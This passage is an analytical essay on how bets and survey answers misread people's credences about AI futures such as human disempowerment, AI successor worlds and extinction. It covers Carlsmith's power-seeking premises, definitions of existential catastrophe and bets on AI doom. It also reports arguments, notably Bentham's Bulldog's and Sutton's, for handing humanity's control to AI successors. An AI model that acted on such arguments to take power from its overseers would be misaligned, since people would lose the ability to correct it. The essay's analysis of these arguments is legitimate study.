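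Comfortable disempowerment may resemble the downhearted husband's case. People would be alive and could spend money, but it might do less for them. If this were because life under AI rule had lost some of its savour, every sum might be worth half as much as before, and people's bets would give no sign of the change, as with Smith. If it were because people were much richer, the credence inferred from their bets would vary slightly with the size of the prize. Suppose a person would have $100,000 under human control and $10 million under comfortable disempowerment, and that her utility grows with the logarithm of her wealth, as Bernoulli proposed. She thinks the two outcomes equally likely. An observer would infer from her bets a credence in disempowerment of 1.0 percent with prizes of $100, and 1.4 percent with prizes of $100,000, because she is so rich under disempowerment that even large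 sums keep nearly all their value per dollar.

In principle, an observer would notice this discrepancy because it violates the fourth postulate. Tsakas gives an example with the same structure, in which the woman would receive a side payment if her husband recovered. The observer does not know about the payment, and it changes her attitude to further sums in that state so much that no single utility function fits her choices in both states. In the AI case, though, the observer would need prizes as large as the person's present wealth to see a difference of less than half a percentage point. It is also not certain that money would lose value at all. AI systems could make most goods cheap without increasing the supply of old houses or beachfront land, and someone who badly wanted those might value a dollar as much as before.

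The error goes in the opposite direction for someone AI would make poor. Suppose a translator has $100,000 and would be left with $10,000 if AI systems took over her trade. Her credence that this will happen is 0.1. Her utility is again logarithmic, so an extra dollar would be worth ten times as much to her after the loss. An observer who inferred her credence from small bets, without knowing how much she stood to lose, would put it at 0.53 and wrongly report that she expects AI to take over her trade.

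Like the cautious husband's, the translator's attitude to risk would change too. With prizes of $100,000, her bets suggest a credence of 0.28 instead of 0.53. An observer could notice a gap that large and would know that he could not infer her beliefs from her bets, but he would still not know that her actual credence was 0.1.

It is hard to find a case like the ascetic's when the prizes are money, because a person who does not want money can usually give it away. Smith could too, unless something prevented him. Prizes that a person can't get rid of make better examples. Fame as a leading critic of AI might be welcome while humans are in control but dangerous under AI systems that punished their opponents. A person would then prefer a ticket that never wins anything to one that awards this fame only if AI takes over.

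### Liking a future and having a use for prizes in it

None of the formulas for Mr Smith includes his grief. The downhearted husband gets a utility of 0 from no money whether his wife dies or lives, as though he did not mind which happened. Baccelli could have subtracted a million units from every utility in the state where she dies without changing any bet, because a constant added throughout one state affects all acts equally.

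In the simplest case, the utility of x dollars in a given state has the form

a + b × x,

where a is how much the person likes the state itself and b is how much a dollar is worth to her in it. Bets reflect her credence multiplied by b, and a has no effect on them. A family may dread losing a portrait of a grandparent and still have no reason to insure it, if money would be no more useful to them after the loss than before. Their dread would show in other choices, such as paying for a better lock, because a lock makes the loss less likely.

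The difference matters most for AI successor worlds, because people disagree so strongly about them. Some would welcome AI systems as humanity's heirs, while others think such a world would be a catastrophe even if the remaining humans lived well. Suppose one person of each kind has a credence of 0.3 in a successor world. The first values that world itself at plus 1,000, and the second at minus 1,000. If both would value a dollar there half as much as under human control, they will make identical bets, and an observer who ignores this difference in the dollar's value will infer a credence of 18 percent for each. The observer underestimates both credences and can't tell which person would welcome the successor world.

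Now suppose the enthusiast would want money in the successor world to take part in it, for instance by buying computing power, so that a dollar there is worth twice as much to her as under human control. The opponent would withdraw from public life, so a dollar there would be worth only a tenth as much to him as under human control. Judging by their bets, an observer would now infer a credence of 46 percent for the enthusiast and 4 percent for the opponent. The observer might take this gap for a deep disagreement about where AI is heading, or for wishful thinking on the enthusiast's part, even though the two agree exactly about the chances.

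The values could just as easily be reversed. The opponent might need every dollar to pay for a refuge, while the enthusiast might expect to be so content that she no longer cared about money. The opponent would then bet more heavily on the successor world than the enthusiast. So an observer who knows that someone dreads an outcome still can't tell whether her bets overstate or understate her credence in it. To correct for this, he would have to ask what she would do with the money.

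### Writing the state into the consequence

Savage's response to Mr Smith was that the example describes the consequences badly. Smith might get "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded", rather than just "$50". These are different consequences, as the picnicker's swim and her idle afternoon with a racket were, so it is no surprise that they differ in utility. On this description, no consequence changes its value from one state to another, and the violations of the third and fourth postulates disappear.

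This is hard to fault as a description of what people care about. Fifty dollars in a world run by humans may well be a different good from fifty dollars in a world run by AI systems. But Savage's theorem then requires preferences over impossible acts, as it did with the taxi ride in the rain on a dry evening. One such act gives Smith "$50 and the operation has succeeded" whatever happens, even if the operation fails. Aumann raised the point in his letter with the nonsensical act "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise". *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* (Schipper, 2016) quotes the line.

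With the four AI futures and only two sums of money, $0 and $50, there are eight consequences, such as "$50 and humans are in control". An act assigns one of the eight to each of the four futures, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 acts. Only 16 of them are possible. The rest include acts that yield "$50 and humans are in control" in the state where humans are extinct. A person might be able to imagine that Mrs Smith died on the operating table and came back to life, but it is much less clear what it would mean to imagine that humans are both extinct and in control.

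Savage can't drop the impossible acts, because his method depends on them. He defines a preference between two consequences as a preference between two constant acts, each of which yields its consequence in every state. After the redescription, every constant act is impossible. His test of which of two events a person thinks more likely also requires the same prize on both. To find out whether she thinks human control is more likely than extinction, an observer must offer her a consequence that she could receive in either state, and after the redescription no such consequence exists.

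Baccelli also objects that the reply would rule out every conceivable case of state-dependent utility, including the ordinary ones that insurance economists study. Savage presented his third and fourth postulates as conditions that preferences might or might not meet, but under the redescription, no case that could violate them can arise.

Schipper considers three ways of dealing with impossible acts and finds each unsatisfactory. One is to keep only the states in which every consequence is available. For AI, that would mean leaving out extinction, which amounts to assuming that it has no chance of happening. Another is to allow impossible acts. People sometimes sign contracts that contradict themselves, but these end in court because the parties disagree about what they provide, so it is unclear what a choice between such contracts would reveal about belief.

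The remaining option is to allow only possible acts. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) takes a related approach and gives each state its own set of consequences, on the grounds that a common set "makes no sense" when there is a risk of death or serious injury. Schipper notes that theories of this type need at least two consequences in every state. If extinction has only one, every possible act has that same consequence there, so the theory makes extinction null however likely the person thinks it is.

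For someone who maximises expected utility, this makes no difference to what she should choose. It can matter to someone who is unsure of the probabilities. She might follow a rule called maxmin expected utility, which is to calculate each act's expected utility under every set of probabilities she takes seriously, then choose the act whose lowest result is highest. Schipper gives an example with three states, the last of which could be extinction. Act A yields 132 in the first state and 0 in the second, act B yields 36 and 60, and both yield −36 in the third. She takes two sets of probabilities seriously: 1/3 for each state, or 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A has expected values of 32 and 24, and B has 20 and 30, so she chooses A. If she leaves out the third state and scales up the other probabilities so that they sum to 1, A has 66 and 44, and B has 48 and 52, so she chooses B. The chance of extinction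 can therefore change her choice between two acts whose results differ only if humans survive.

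## Outcomes whose description contains a value judgement

People could recognise the AI futures in the examples so far whether or not they minded them. With human extinction, for instance, either the last human has died or someone is still alive. A person's choices are consistent with many different credences in such an event, but she may still have a definite credence and could report it.

Many published estimates of AI risk have a different problem, which remains even if everyone reports their credences honestly. They give the probability of an "existential catastrophe", "doom" or an "extremely bad" outcome, and a future counts as one of these only if it is bad enough. Until someone settles how good or bad the possible futures are, these labels don't specify events that anyone could have a credence in.

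Suppose P(w) is a person's credence in a fully described future w, V(w) is the value she puts on that future, and t is the value below which she calls a future a catastrophe. Then

P(catastrophe) = the sum of P(w) over all futures w for which V(w) is below t.

Two people with the same credences can give different probabilities of catastrophe. Suppose both assign 0.6 to human control, 0.2 to comfortable disempowerment, 0.1 to an AI successor world and 0.1 to extinction. If one counts everything except human control as a catastrophe, her answer is 0.4, and if the other counts only extinction, his is 0.1. Better methods of finding out their beliefs would not remove the difference, because they already agree about what will happen.

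### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. People who agree about everything that will happen can still disagree about what is desirable. Because the definition refers to intelligent life from Earth rather than to humans, a world without humans might not count as a catastrophe if their AI successors achieved something desirable.

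The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that Ord's "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Ord deliberately leaves open how to measure potential, but he mentions two ways: the value of the best future still available to us, and the expected value of the future if we followed the best possible policy.

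Carlsmith finds difficulties with both approaches. Suppose the AI systems that take over could create a wonderful world but almost certainly won't. That world is still open, in the sense that jumping out of a window is open to someone who won't do it. So if a catastrophe has to make the best open future worse, no catastrophe has occurred. Defining a catastrophe as a large fall in the expected value of the future avoids this result, but then bad news can be a catastrophe. If astronomers discovered that the universe was much smaller than they thought, the expected value of the future could fall drastically even though nothing had happened to anyone.

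Carlsmith's working definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths along which human civilisation could realistically develop. He invites readers to substitute a definition they prefer. This keeps his argument general, but two readers who both put the probability of existential catastrophe at 5 percent may have different events in mind.

### Carlsmith's last premise

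Carlsmith, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. His argument has six premises, and he gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, in short | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% |
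| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% |
| This will constitute an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The first five premises are about what will happen, and multiplying their probabilities gives a 5.4 percent chance of permanent disempowerment. The last premise is about how bad that would be. Including it lowers the result to 5.1 percent, which Carlsmith rounds to 5. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

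Carlsmith admits that he had not thought much about the last premise. He considers several reasons to doubt it. The AI systems might be conscious, enjoy their existence or share some human values, and perhaps all sufficiently intelligent beings end up with similar aims. He rejects the argument that their aims would converge because they would recognise which aims are right. His counterexample is a program built to lose at chess, which would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent.

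Other people have been less confident than Carlsmith in the last premise. Most reviewers of his report who estimated it separately gave it between 50 and 98 percent, and the one who chose 50 thought the AI systems' values might be better than ours. In 2023 a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction, gave it 40 percent. If Carlsmith had used 40 percent and kept his other numbers, his total would have been 2.2 percent, even though his estimate of the chance of disempowerment would have been the same.

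The effect is easier to see with a larger credence in disempowerment. Suppose Ruth and Omar both put it at 0.3. Ruth gives the last premise 0.95, so her probability of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. Omar gives it 0.2, so his is 0.06. Her probability is almost five times his, yet they may expect the same things to happen. The next table shows how this could happen when both divide disempowerment into the same three cases and agree on the chance of each.

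| If humans are disempowered | Chance, according to both | Ruth's verdict | Omar's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people live in poverty or fear | 0.20 | catastrophe | catastrophe |
| People live in comfort, but AI systems never let them leave the solar system | 0.75 | catastrophe | no catastrophe |
| People live in comfort, and they and happy, conscious AI systems settle other stars | 0.05 | no catastrophe | no catastrophe |

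Ruth adds the first two rows and gets 0.95, while Omar counts only the first and gets 0.20. The whole difference comes from the middle row, which Omar considers a good life for everyone and Ruth considers the loss of almost everything humanity could have achieved.

A disagreement about facts could produce the same numbers. Suppose Ruth and Omar both counted only poverty and fear as a catastrophe, but Ruth thought there was a 95 percent chance that these would follow disempowerment and Omar thought there was a 20 percent chance. They would again report 0.285 and 0.06. Even someone who saw their separate figures for the last premise could not tell whether they disagreed about the facts or about what counts as a catastrophe. The superforecasters' 40 percent is ambiguous in the same way, because they may have expected kinder AI systems than Carlsmith did or may have minded disempowerment less.

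Giving the last premise its own line at least lets readers replace it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also treats the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe as a separate step. "Disempowerment" needs clarifying too. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three notions of it and argues that many of them could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. But people can specify which notion they mean by describing in more detail who controls what, without deciding whether it would be bad.

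### How surveys word the event

Survey questions about AI differ in how much the answers depend on the respondent's values. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 47.9 percent of respondents in the AIMS survey of the American public agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". Respondents had to decide what "likely" meant, but not whether extinction would be bad. The survey also reused a question from the polling company YouGov about how concerned people were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". This event is equally clear, but concern depends on values as well as beliefs. A respondent might be unconcerned because she thinks the end of the human race is very unlikely, or because she wouldn't mind it.

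The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question was how good or bad "for humans" high-level machine intelligence (AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would be. The worst option was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Extinction is only an example, so a respondent could have chosen this option with a worldwide dictatorship in mind. But the words "for humans" specify whose interests count, so someone who would welcome AI successors could consistently call extinction extremely bad for humans and good overall.

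AI Impacts therefore asked follow-up questions to find out how much of the "extremely bad" answer came from extinction or something comparable. Each participant received one of three versions, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause was future AI advances in one version, human inability to control advanced AI systems in another, and AI advances within the next 100 years in the third.

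This wording is more descriptive, but a respondent's values can still affect how they read "similarly" and "severe". They might take the words to mean that humans lose as much power as they would by dying out, or that the outcome is about as bad as dying out. Suppose a researcher gives extinction 2 percent, harsh AI rule 5 percent and comfortable disempowerment 20 percent. She would answer 27 percent if she goes by the loss of power, but might answer 7 percent if she goes by how bad the outcome is and thinks comfortable disempowerment is far less bad than extinction.

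The median answer to the first version was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University using an adapted version, which added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI development. Before the event, the median answer was in the range from 40 to 60 percent. The paper lists the new wording as a possible reason for the difference, along with the self-selected audience and more than two years of AI progress, so it is impossible to tell how much the wording contributed.

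Estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of doom, are even less clear. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) defines it as the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI, but a footnote gives the broader meaning of "existentially catastrophic outcomes". Someone who assigns a probability of 10 percent to extinction and 50 percent to an empty, comfortable future under AI rule could have a p(doom) of 10 percent by the first meaning and 60 percent by the second.

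In an informal online poll, effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, were given a list of scenarios in order of badness, from astronomical suffering through extinction and bloodless AI takeovers to rising inequality. They chose the mildest one that they still counted as doom. About 80 percent of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The organiser did, and gave 15 percent to mass loss of life and 60 percent to disempowerment without it. The organiser's p(doom) was therefore 75 percent if disempowerment counts and 15 percent if it does not. The sample is tiny, but it shows that even people who discuss the subject often do not share a definition.

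One respondent objected that the scenarios in the middle of the list are unstable, because humans who are powerless and in the way would soon be dead. Someone who therefore expects either extinction or a flourishing human civilisation would give the same probability of doom under every definition. The more likely a person thinks the disputed futures are, the more the definition matters.

### Who would welcome AI successors

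An AI successor world is one of the most disputed of these futures, and some people hope for one. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" in 1988. The computer scientist Richard Sutton expects AI to succeed humans, and argued in 2025 that people could be as proud of it as of their offspring. Daniel Faggella, who writes about the long-term future of AI, would welcome only a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people should be glad to let it determine the future.

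In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a detailed case for giving up human control. The blogger argues that future AI systems could be more virtuous and intelligent than humans, and fast enough to cope with very rapid technological change, so the best future would leave most high-stakes decisions to them. Humans would then be "disempowered in some sense", but they need not die out and could keep control of the nearby part of space. The blogger would first require the AI systems to show that they have no hidden aims, are good at moral philosophy, hold coherent preferences, change their values for good reasons, and have made good decisions when less was at stake.

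Bentham's Bulldog guesses that, if there are moral truths, a future left mainly to humans would have less than 1 percent of the value of one that such AI systems could create. On the simpler of Ord's two measures, permanently ruling out the handover would then be an existential catastrophe, because the best future still possible would have a small fraction of the value of the best one possible before. Someone with these values could report a high probability of existential catastrophe because she was confident that humans would stay in control.

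Other writers think the answer depends on what the successors are like. In an essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called an AI that does not share our aims a "good successor" if we should be happy to hand the world over to it. In one of his thought experiments, we simulate civilisations and hand control only to those that seem kind. The blog post *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* stresses his distinction between an AI that deserves moral consideration and one whose control of the future would be desirable. Most people, for example, think animals deserve moral consideration but do not want to put them in charge. Christiano concludes that we should still prefer an AI that shares our aims. One reader replied that a civilisation we would be happy to hand the world to must share our values at some level, so it is not really unaligned.

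*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* takes a more favourable view of AI systems that do not share human aims. It says many people expect little good from such systems because they picture the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that turns everything into paperclips. Its argument is partly factual, about what AI systems will be like. Some people who share this outlook add the moral argument that wanting humans to stay in charge simply because they are human is an arbitrary preference for one's own species.

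Opponents of AI succession argue that people alive today would gain nothing from a splendid civilisation that had replaced them, so someone who cares mainly about those people has little reason to welcome it. They also argue that an AI indifferent to suffering might build vast numbers of worker systems that feel pain, if pain were an efficient way to control them. Carlsmith notes that the atrocities intelligent humans have committed give little reason to hope that intelligence brings kindness. But he does not claim that humans have a deep right to power over AI. He thinks sharing power with conscious AI systems may be the right path, but he wants humans to choose it knowingly. His last premise covers only unintended disempowerment, so a reader could accept it and still welcome the handover that Bentham's Bulldog recommends.

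Some of these disagreements are purely moral, such as whether human control matters for its own sake. Others are about what the successors would feel and do.

### When one label covers different worlds

A factual disagreement can easily be mistaken for a moral one when a single label covers futures of very different value. Suppose Ada and Ben have the same values. Both assign 100 to a successor world full of happy, conscious AI systems, and −100 to one whose machines feel nothing. Ada thinks the inhabitants of a successor world would be conscious with probability 0.9, while Ben puts the probability at 0.1. The expected value of a successor world is therefore 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 for Ada and −80 for Ben. They seem to have opposite values, but they would agree on the value of a successor world if they learned whether its inhabitants would be conscious.

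Savage discussed the general problem. His theory strictly applies to someone who makes a single decision about how to live her whole life, taking every possibility into account, a setting he called the grand world. Real people make smaller decisions in small worlds, grouping many possibilities into a few states and treating the value of each prize as settled. In one of his examples, Jones is choosing between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his $1,000. How much he will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets his long holiday somewhere warm. A consequence in the small world, such as owning the convertible, is therefore an act in the grand world, because its result still depends on the state.

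Bets in a small world can suggest the wrong credences. Suppose Ada and Ben both think there are only two possible outcomes, human control and an AI successor world, and that the two are equally likely. They give their winnings to a fund that improves the lives of the world's inhabitants. A gift of $100 does 10 units of good if the inhabitants are humans or conscious AI systems, and none if they are machines that feel nothing.

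| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in human control | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Credence in conscious successors | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Credence in unconscious successors | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Average good done by $100 in a successor world | 9 | 1 |
| Credence in a successor world that their bets suggest | 0.47 | 0.09 |

The last row follows from a formula of Savage's. For any small-world event B, the credence that a person's bets suggest is

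Q(B) = P(B) × (average gain from the prize if B happens) / (average gain from the prize overall).

Ada's average gain is 9 in a successor world and 10 under human control, or 9.5 overall, so her bets suggest a probability of 0.5 × 9/9.5 = 0.47. Ben's average gain is 1 in a successor world and 5.5 overall, so his bets suggest a probability of 0.5 × 1/5.5 = 0.09.

Ada and Ben disagree only about whether the AI systems in a successor world would be conscious. An observer who divides outcomes only into "human control" and "AI successor world" is likely to misread their bets. If he assumes that a gift is worth the same in both outcomes, he will conclude that Ada thinks a successor world is about five times as likely as Ben does. If he then learns that they both give it a probability of 0.5, he will conclude that Ben cares much less about helping AI systems.

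He can't detect the mistake from their bets. Larger gifts do proportionally more good in both of his states, so neither Ada nor Ben violates the third or fourth postulate. Savage used the term "pseudo-microcosm" for a small world that satisfies all his postulates but may yield the wrong probabilities. It is a true microcosm only if exchanging one prize for another brings the same average gain in every small-world state. Savage was surprised to find that only the probabilities can be wrong. A prize's average value in the grand world is always a correct utility for it in the small world.

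Savage thought there was little danger of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm, but he could not find a practical test for one and called this "ground for caution". He was confident about cases such as a lottery, because the numbers drawn from a drum don't affect what a car or a thousand dollars is worth to an ordinary person, except through the prizes. Unlike a lottery draw, the arrival of AI successors could change who is there to benefit from a prize and what they can do with it.

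### Splitting the event into parts

One remedy for both value-defined events and coarse outcomes is to ask for credences in narrower events, described without words like "catastrophe". Instead of 0.285 and 0.06, Ruth and Omar would both report 0.06 for disempowerment with poverty or fear, 0.225 for comfort within the solar system and 0.015 for a shared future among the stars. Readers could then see that the two agree, and could add up the cases they themselves consider catastrophic. Ada and Ben would report different credences in conscious successors, which would make it clear that they differ in their beliefs rather than their values.

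Splitting helps an interviewer more than someone who studies bets. If an observer offered Ada separate tickets on human control, conscious successors and unconscious successors, her bets on the first two would correctly show that she thinks them about equally likely, at odds of 10 to 9. But she would pay nothing for the third ticket, however likely she thought that outcome was, because a gift does no good among machines that feel nothing. The event is conatively null for her, so her bets would not determine her total credence in a successor world.

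It is also hard to know how much detail a description needs. Ten yes-or-no questions about a future, such as whether the AI systems are conscious and whether people can still vote, distinguish 1,024 cases. An interviewer could ignore the distinctions that don't affect the future's value, but those depend on the audience. Someone who cares only about people alive today doesn't need to know whether the successors would be conscious, while Ada and Ben care about little else. Values therefore still influence which questions are worth asking, although answering the questions doesn't require a value judgement.

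Asking about outcomes in more detail may also change people's answers. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2016) gives axioms under which a person who starts to describe outcomes or states in more detail revises her utilities and probabilities by definite rules. Real people may be less systematic. Carlsmith warns that people who work through a long chain of premises may not fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the overall probability. Very precise descriptions can also leave out scenarios that a forecaster meant to include.

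Even so, splitting is the better remedy when people want to compare or combine forecasts. If Ruth and Omar mean different things by "catastrophe", the average of Ruth's 0.285 and Omar's 0.06, about 0.17, is not a probability for any one event. If they report the three cases separately, each average concerns a single event.

### Credences in moral claims

Another remedy is to keep the word "catastrophe" and treat moral claims as things a person can be unsure of. Someone might know exactly what a future would be like and still not know whether it would be good. Bentham's Bulldog mentions two theories about the value of populations. According to totalism, the total wellbeing of everyone who exists is what matters. According to critical-level theories, adding a happy life is an improvement only if its wellbeing is above a certain level. Trillions of AI minds with barely happy lives could be wonderful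 under the first theory and terrible under the second. A person with a credence of 0.6 in totalism and 0.4 in a critical-level theory might then say that such a world has a 0.4 chance of being a catastrophe.

If a forecaster has credences in moral claims, she can give an existential catastrophe a probability, and Carlsmith's 95 percent may be partly a moral credence. But the combined number is no more useful to people with other moral views. They still have to replace the forecaster's moral credences with their own, which they can do only if she has reported her moral and empirical credences separately.

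A yes-or-no verdict also discards information about how bad an outcome would be. Suppose a catastrophe means losing at least 90 percent of the future's value. Someone certain that disempowerment would mean losing 89 percent must give the last premise a probability of 0, and someone certain of 91 percent must give it 1. Their views are almost the same, but the first reports no chance of catastrophe from disempowerment, while the second reports a chance equal to her probability of disempowerment.

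It is also unclear what a moral credence is about if there are no moral truths. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that AI systems then follow a compromise between the theories people would hold after ideal reflection, weighted by how many people would hold each one. If half of humanity would become totalists, totalism would get half the weight. These weights add up to 100 percent, as probabilities do, but they measure a theory's support rather than its chance of being correct.

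Carlsmith considers a different reading, in which a person's credence that an outcome would be a catastrophe is a prediction of what she would think after, say, six months of reflection. This gives the number a definite meaning even if there are no moral truths. But Ruth and Omar would then each be predicting their own views, so her 0.95 and his 0.2 could both be accurate.

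## What bets on AI catastrophe measure

A person can state a probability of catastrophe, however she defines it, without risking any money. Some economists therefore ask people who fear AI to bet on their forecasts. Bryan Caplan has made several such bets since 2017. Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, argued in *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) that people who fear AI could profit from signs of trouble by betting on a fall in the markets. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he observed that few if any were doing so and suggested that deep down they might not expect things to turn out so badly.

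In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its mind about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do any human job as cheaply as a person. Nick Beckstead, who announced the prizes for the fund, estimated a 15 percent chance that humanity would lose control of AGI and go extinct or "drastically curtail its future potential", if AGI arrived by 2070. He defined this number as fair betting odds, at which he would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against the proposition. FTX then went bankrupt, and the prizes probably went unpaid.

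### A ticket that is worthless when it wins

Beckstead's definition, taken literally, can give a number far below the credence it is meant to express. Suppose a person's 15 percent credence consists of 5 percent for extinction, after which money is worth nothing to her, and 10 percent for a curtailed future in which a dollar is worth half as much to her as under human control. By the ticket formula derived earlier, she would pay at most 5.6 cents for a ticket that pays $1 in either case, so her fair betting odds are about 6 percent. To get 15 percent, she has to imagine a bet whose prize would matter equally to her in every state, and for extinction there may be no such prize.

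A ticket that pays only if humanity goes extinct is worth nothing to a buyer, however likely he thinks extinction is, just as a ticket on his wife's death is worth nothing to the devastated Mr Smith. A ticket on survival can sell for too much. In a comment on *When people ask for your P(doom)*, an online discussion of what such estimates mean, one reader describes someone who might die in a car crash and doesn't care what happens to her money if she does. She should be willing to pay almost $100 for a contract that pays $100 if she lives, provided she pays afterwards, because the loss won't matter to her if she dies, and so her bets would suggest that she was certain to survive.

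### Paying the pessimist first

Caplan's solution is to pay the pessimist in advance. In January 2017 he gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms, which count the world as not ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan would therefore win under comfortable disempowerment. Settling the bet requires a value judgement only if no such humans remain, because the outcome then depends on whether AI is using most of the resources of space for things "of little humane value".

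In effect, Yudkowsky sold Caplan a ticket on survival. The advantage over an ordinary bet is that he received money he could use whatever happened later. Let p be the borrower's credence that the world will end before repayment, and r the yearly rate at which he discounts later benefits. Let k be the value to him of a dollar in 2030 if humanity survives, as a multiple of a dollar's value now. Accepting gains him 100 units of value today, at an expected cost of

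200 × (1 − p) × k / (1 + r)^13.

The two are equal when

p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / (2k).

If he does not discount the future and a dollar keeps its value, he breaks even at a credence of 0.5. At a discount rate of 3 percent, (1.03)^13 is 1.47 and the break-even credence falls to 0.27. The table gives other cases, where a 0 means he should accept even if he is sure humanity will survive.

| Value of a dollar in 2030 if humanity survives (now = 1) | No discounting | 3% a year | 5.5% a year |
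|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a borrower accepts and money is his only motive, his credence in catastrophe is at least the number in his cell of the table, but an observer needs to know which cell that is. Someone who expects AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich belongs near the bottom, and an observer learns little from his acceptance about which of the two he expects. Someone who fears losing his job to AI belongs near the top, and would need a much higher credence in catastrophe to accept.

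The last column shows why Caplan called this mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent a year. At that rate he could have doubled his money in 13 years without the bet. His acceptance gives an upper bound on his credence in doom, but that bound also depends on what he could earn elsewhere. If he could earn 2 percent, he should accept at any credence below 0.35, ignoring the risk that Yudkowsky doesn't pay. A borrower who discounted at 5 percent should accept at any credence above 0.06. A lender and a borrower with these rates could therefore both put the chance of doom at 0.2, make this bet with each other, and both expect to gain.

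Refusing the bet shows even less. If a pessimist can borrow $100 from a bank at 3 percent above inflation, she will owe $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and she will still owe nothing if the world ends first. If she has savings, she can spend those instead. Someone who was nearly certain of doom might turn Caplan down for either reason. She also gains nothing by accepting if she sets the $100 aside for repayment, since the bet benefits her only if she spends the money before the end.

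When someone accepts a bet partly for reasons other than money, their acceptance can put a weaker bound on their probability. Yudkowsky's terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect record of winning bets. This was mostly or entirely a joke, but in a $100 bet it may have mattered as much as the money.

A larger bet has the same weakness. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a bet in which Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. In return, Greg Colbourn, who supports the group, will pay €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are still alive. Colbourn put the chance of doom at about 90 percent if AGI arrived, and expected AGI within five years. The terms amount to a loan at 21 percent a year above inflation,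 which looks like a costly way to show conviction.

But Colbourn also wrote that a given sum for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice that sum in 2028. If he would otherwise have given the €20,000 to the same cause, k is below 1/2 and he should have accepted the bet however likely he thought extinction was. He also said that he could not get bank loans, that he expected his investments to more than double if humanity survived, and that his main motive was to show publicly how serious he was. One reader objected that using bets for publicity makes them a worse guide to belief, and Colbourn agreed that publicity was a large part of why he bet.

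Grilo thought the chance of extinction was about one in ten million a year, but his stake doesn't show this either. He estimated he could earn 5 percent a year by investing, or 20 percent over the period, so the bet was worth making if he expected to receive at least 60 percent of the promised sum. If he had fully trusted Colbourn to pay, he would have accepted with any credence in extinction up to 0.4.

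Trust is the main practical obstacle to such bets. In an early proposal for what it called uninsurance policies, Econlib (2012) noted that the pessimist would have difficulty convincing anyone that he would repay. bruce (2025), in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, tried to make repayment easier to enforce. He gave $5,000 to a charity of Colbourn's choice in return for $7,500 later, on condition that more than a billion humans were alive at each payment date. Caplan's bet with Colbourn in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) is for $250 now and $500 in 2030. Discounting matters less because the wait is under four years. At 3 percent a year and a constant value of money, the borrower now breaks even at a credence of about 0.44, so accepting the bet would be better evidence of pessimism than in 2017 if only money were involved.

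### Stakes people already hold

Quoted odds can mislead even when a person's utility is the same function of her total wealth in every state, as the translator's was. In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988), Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed how a person's existing stakes in an event distort the odds she quotes.

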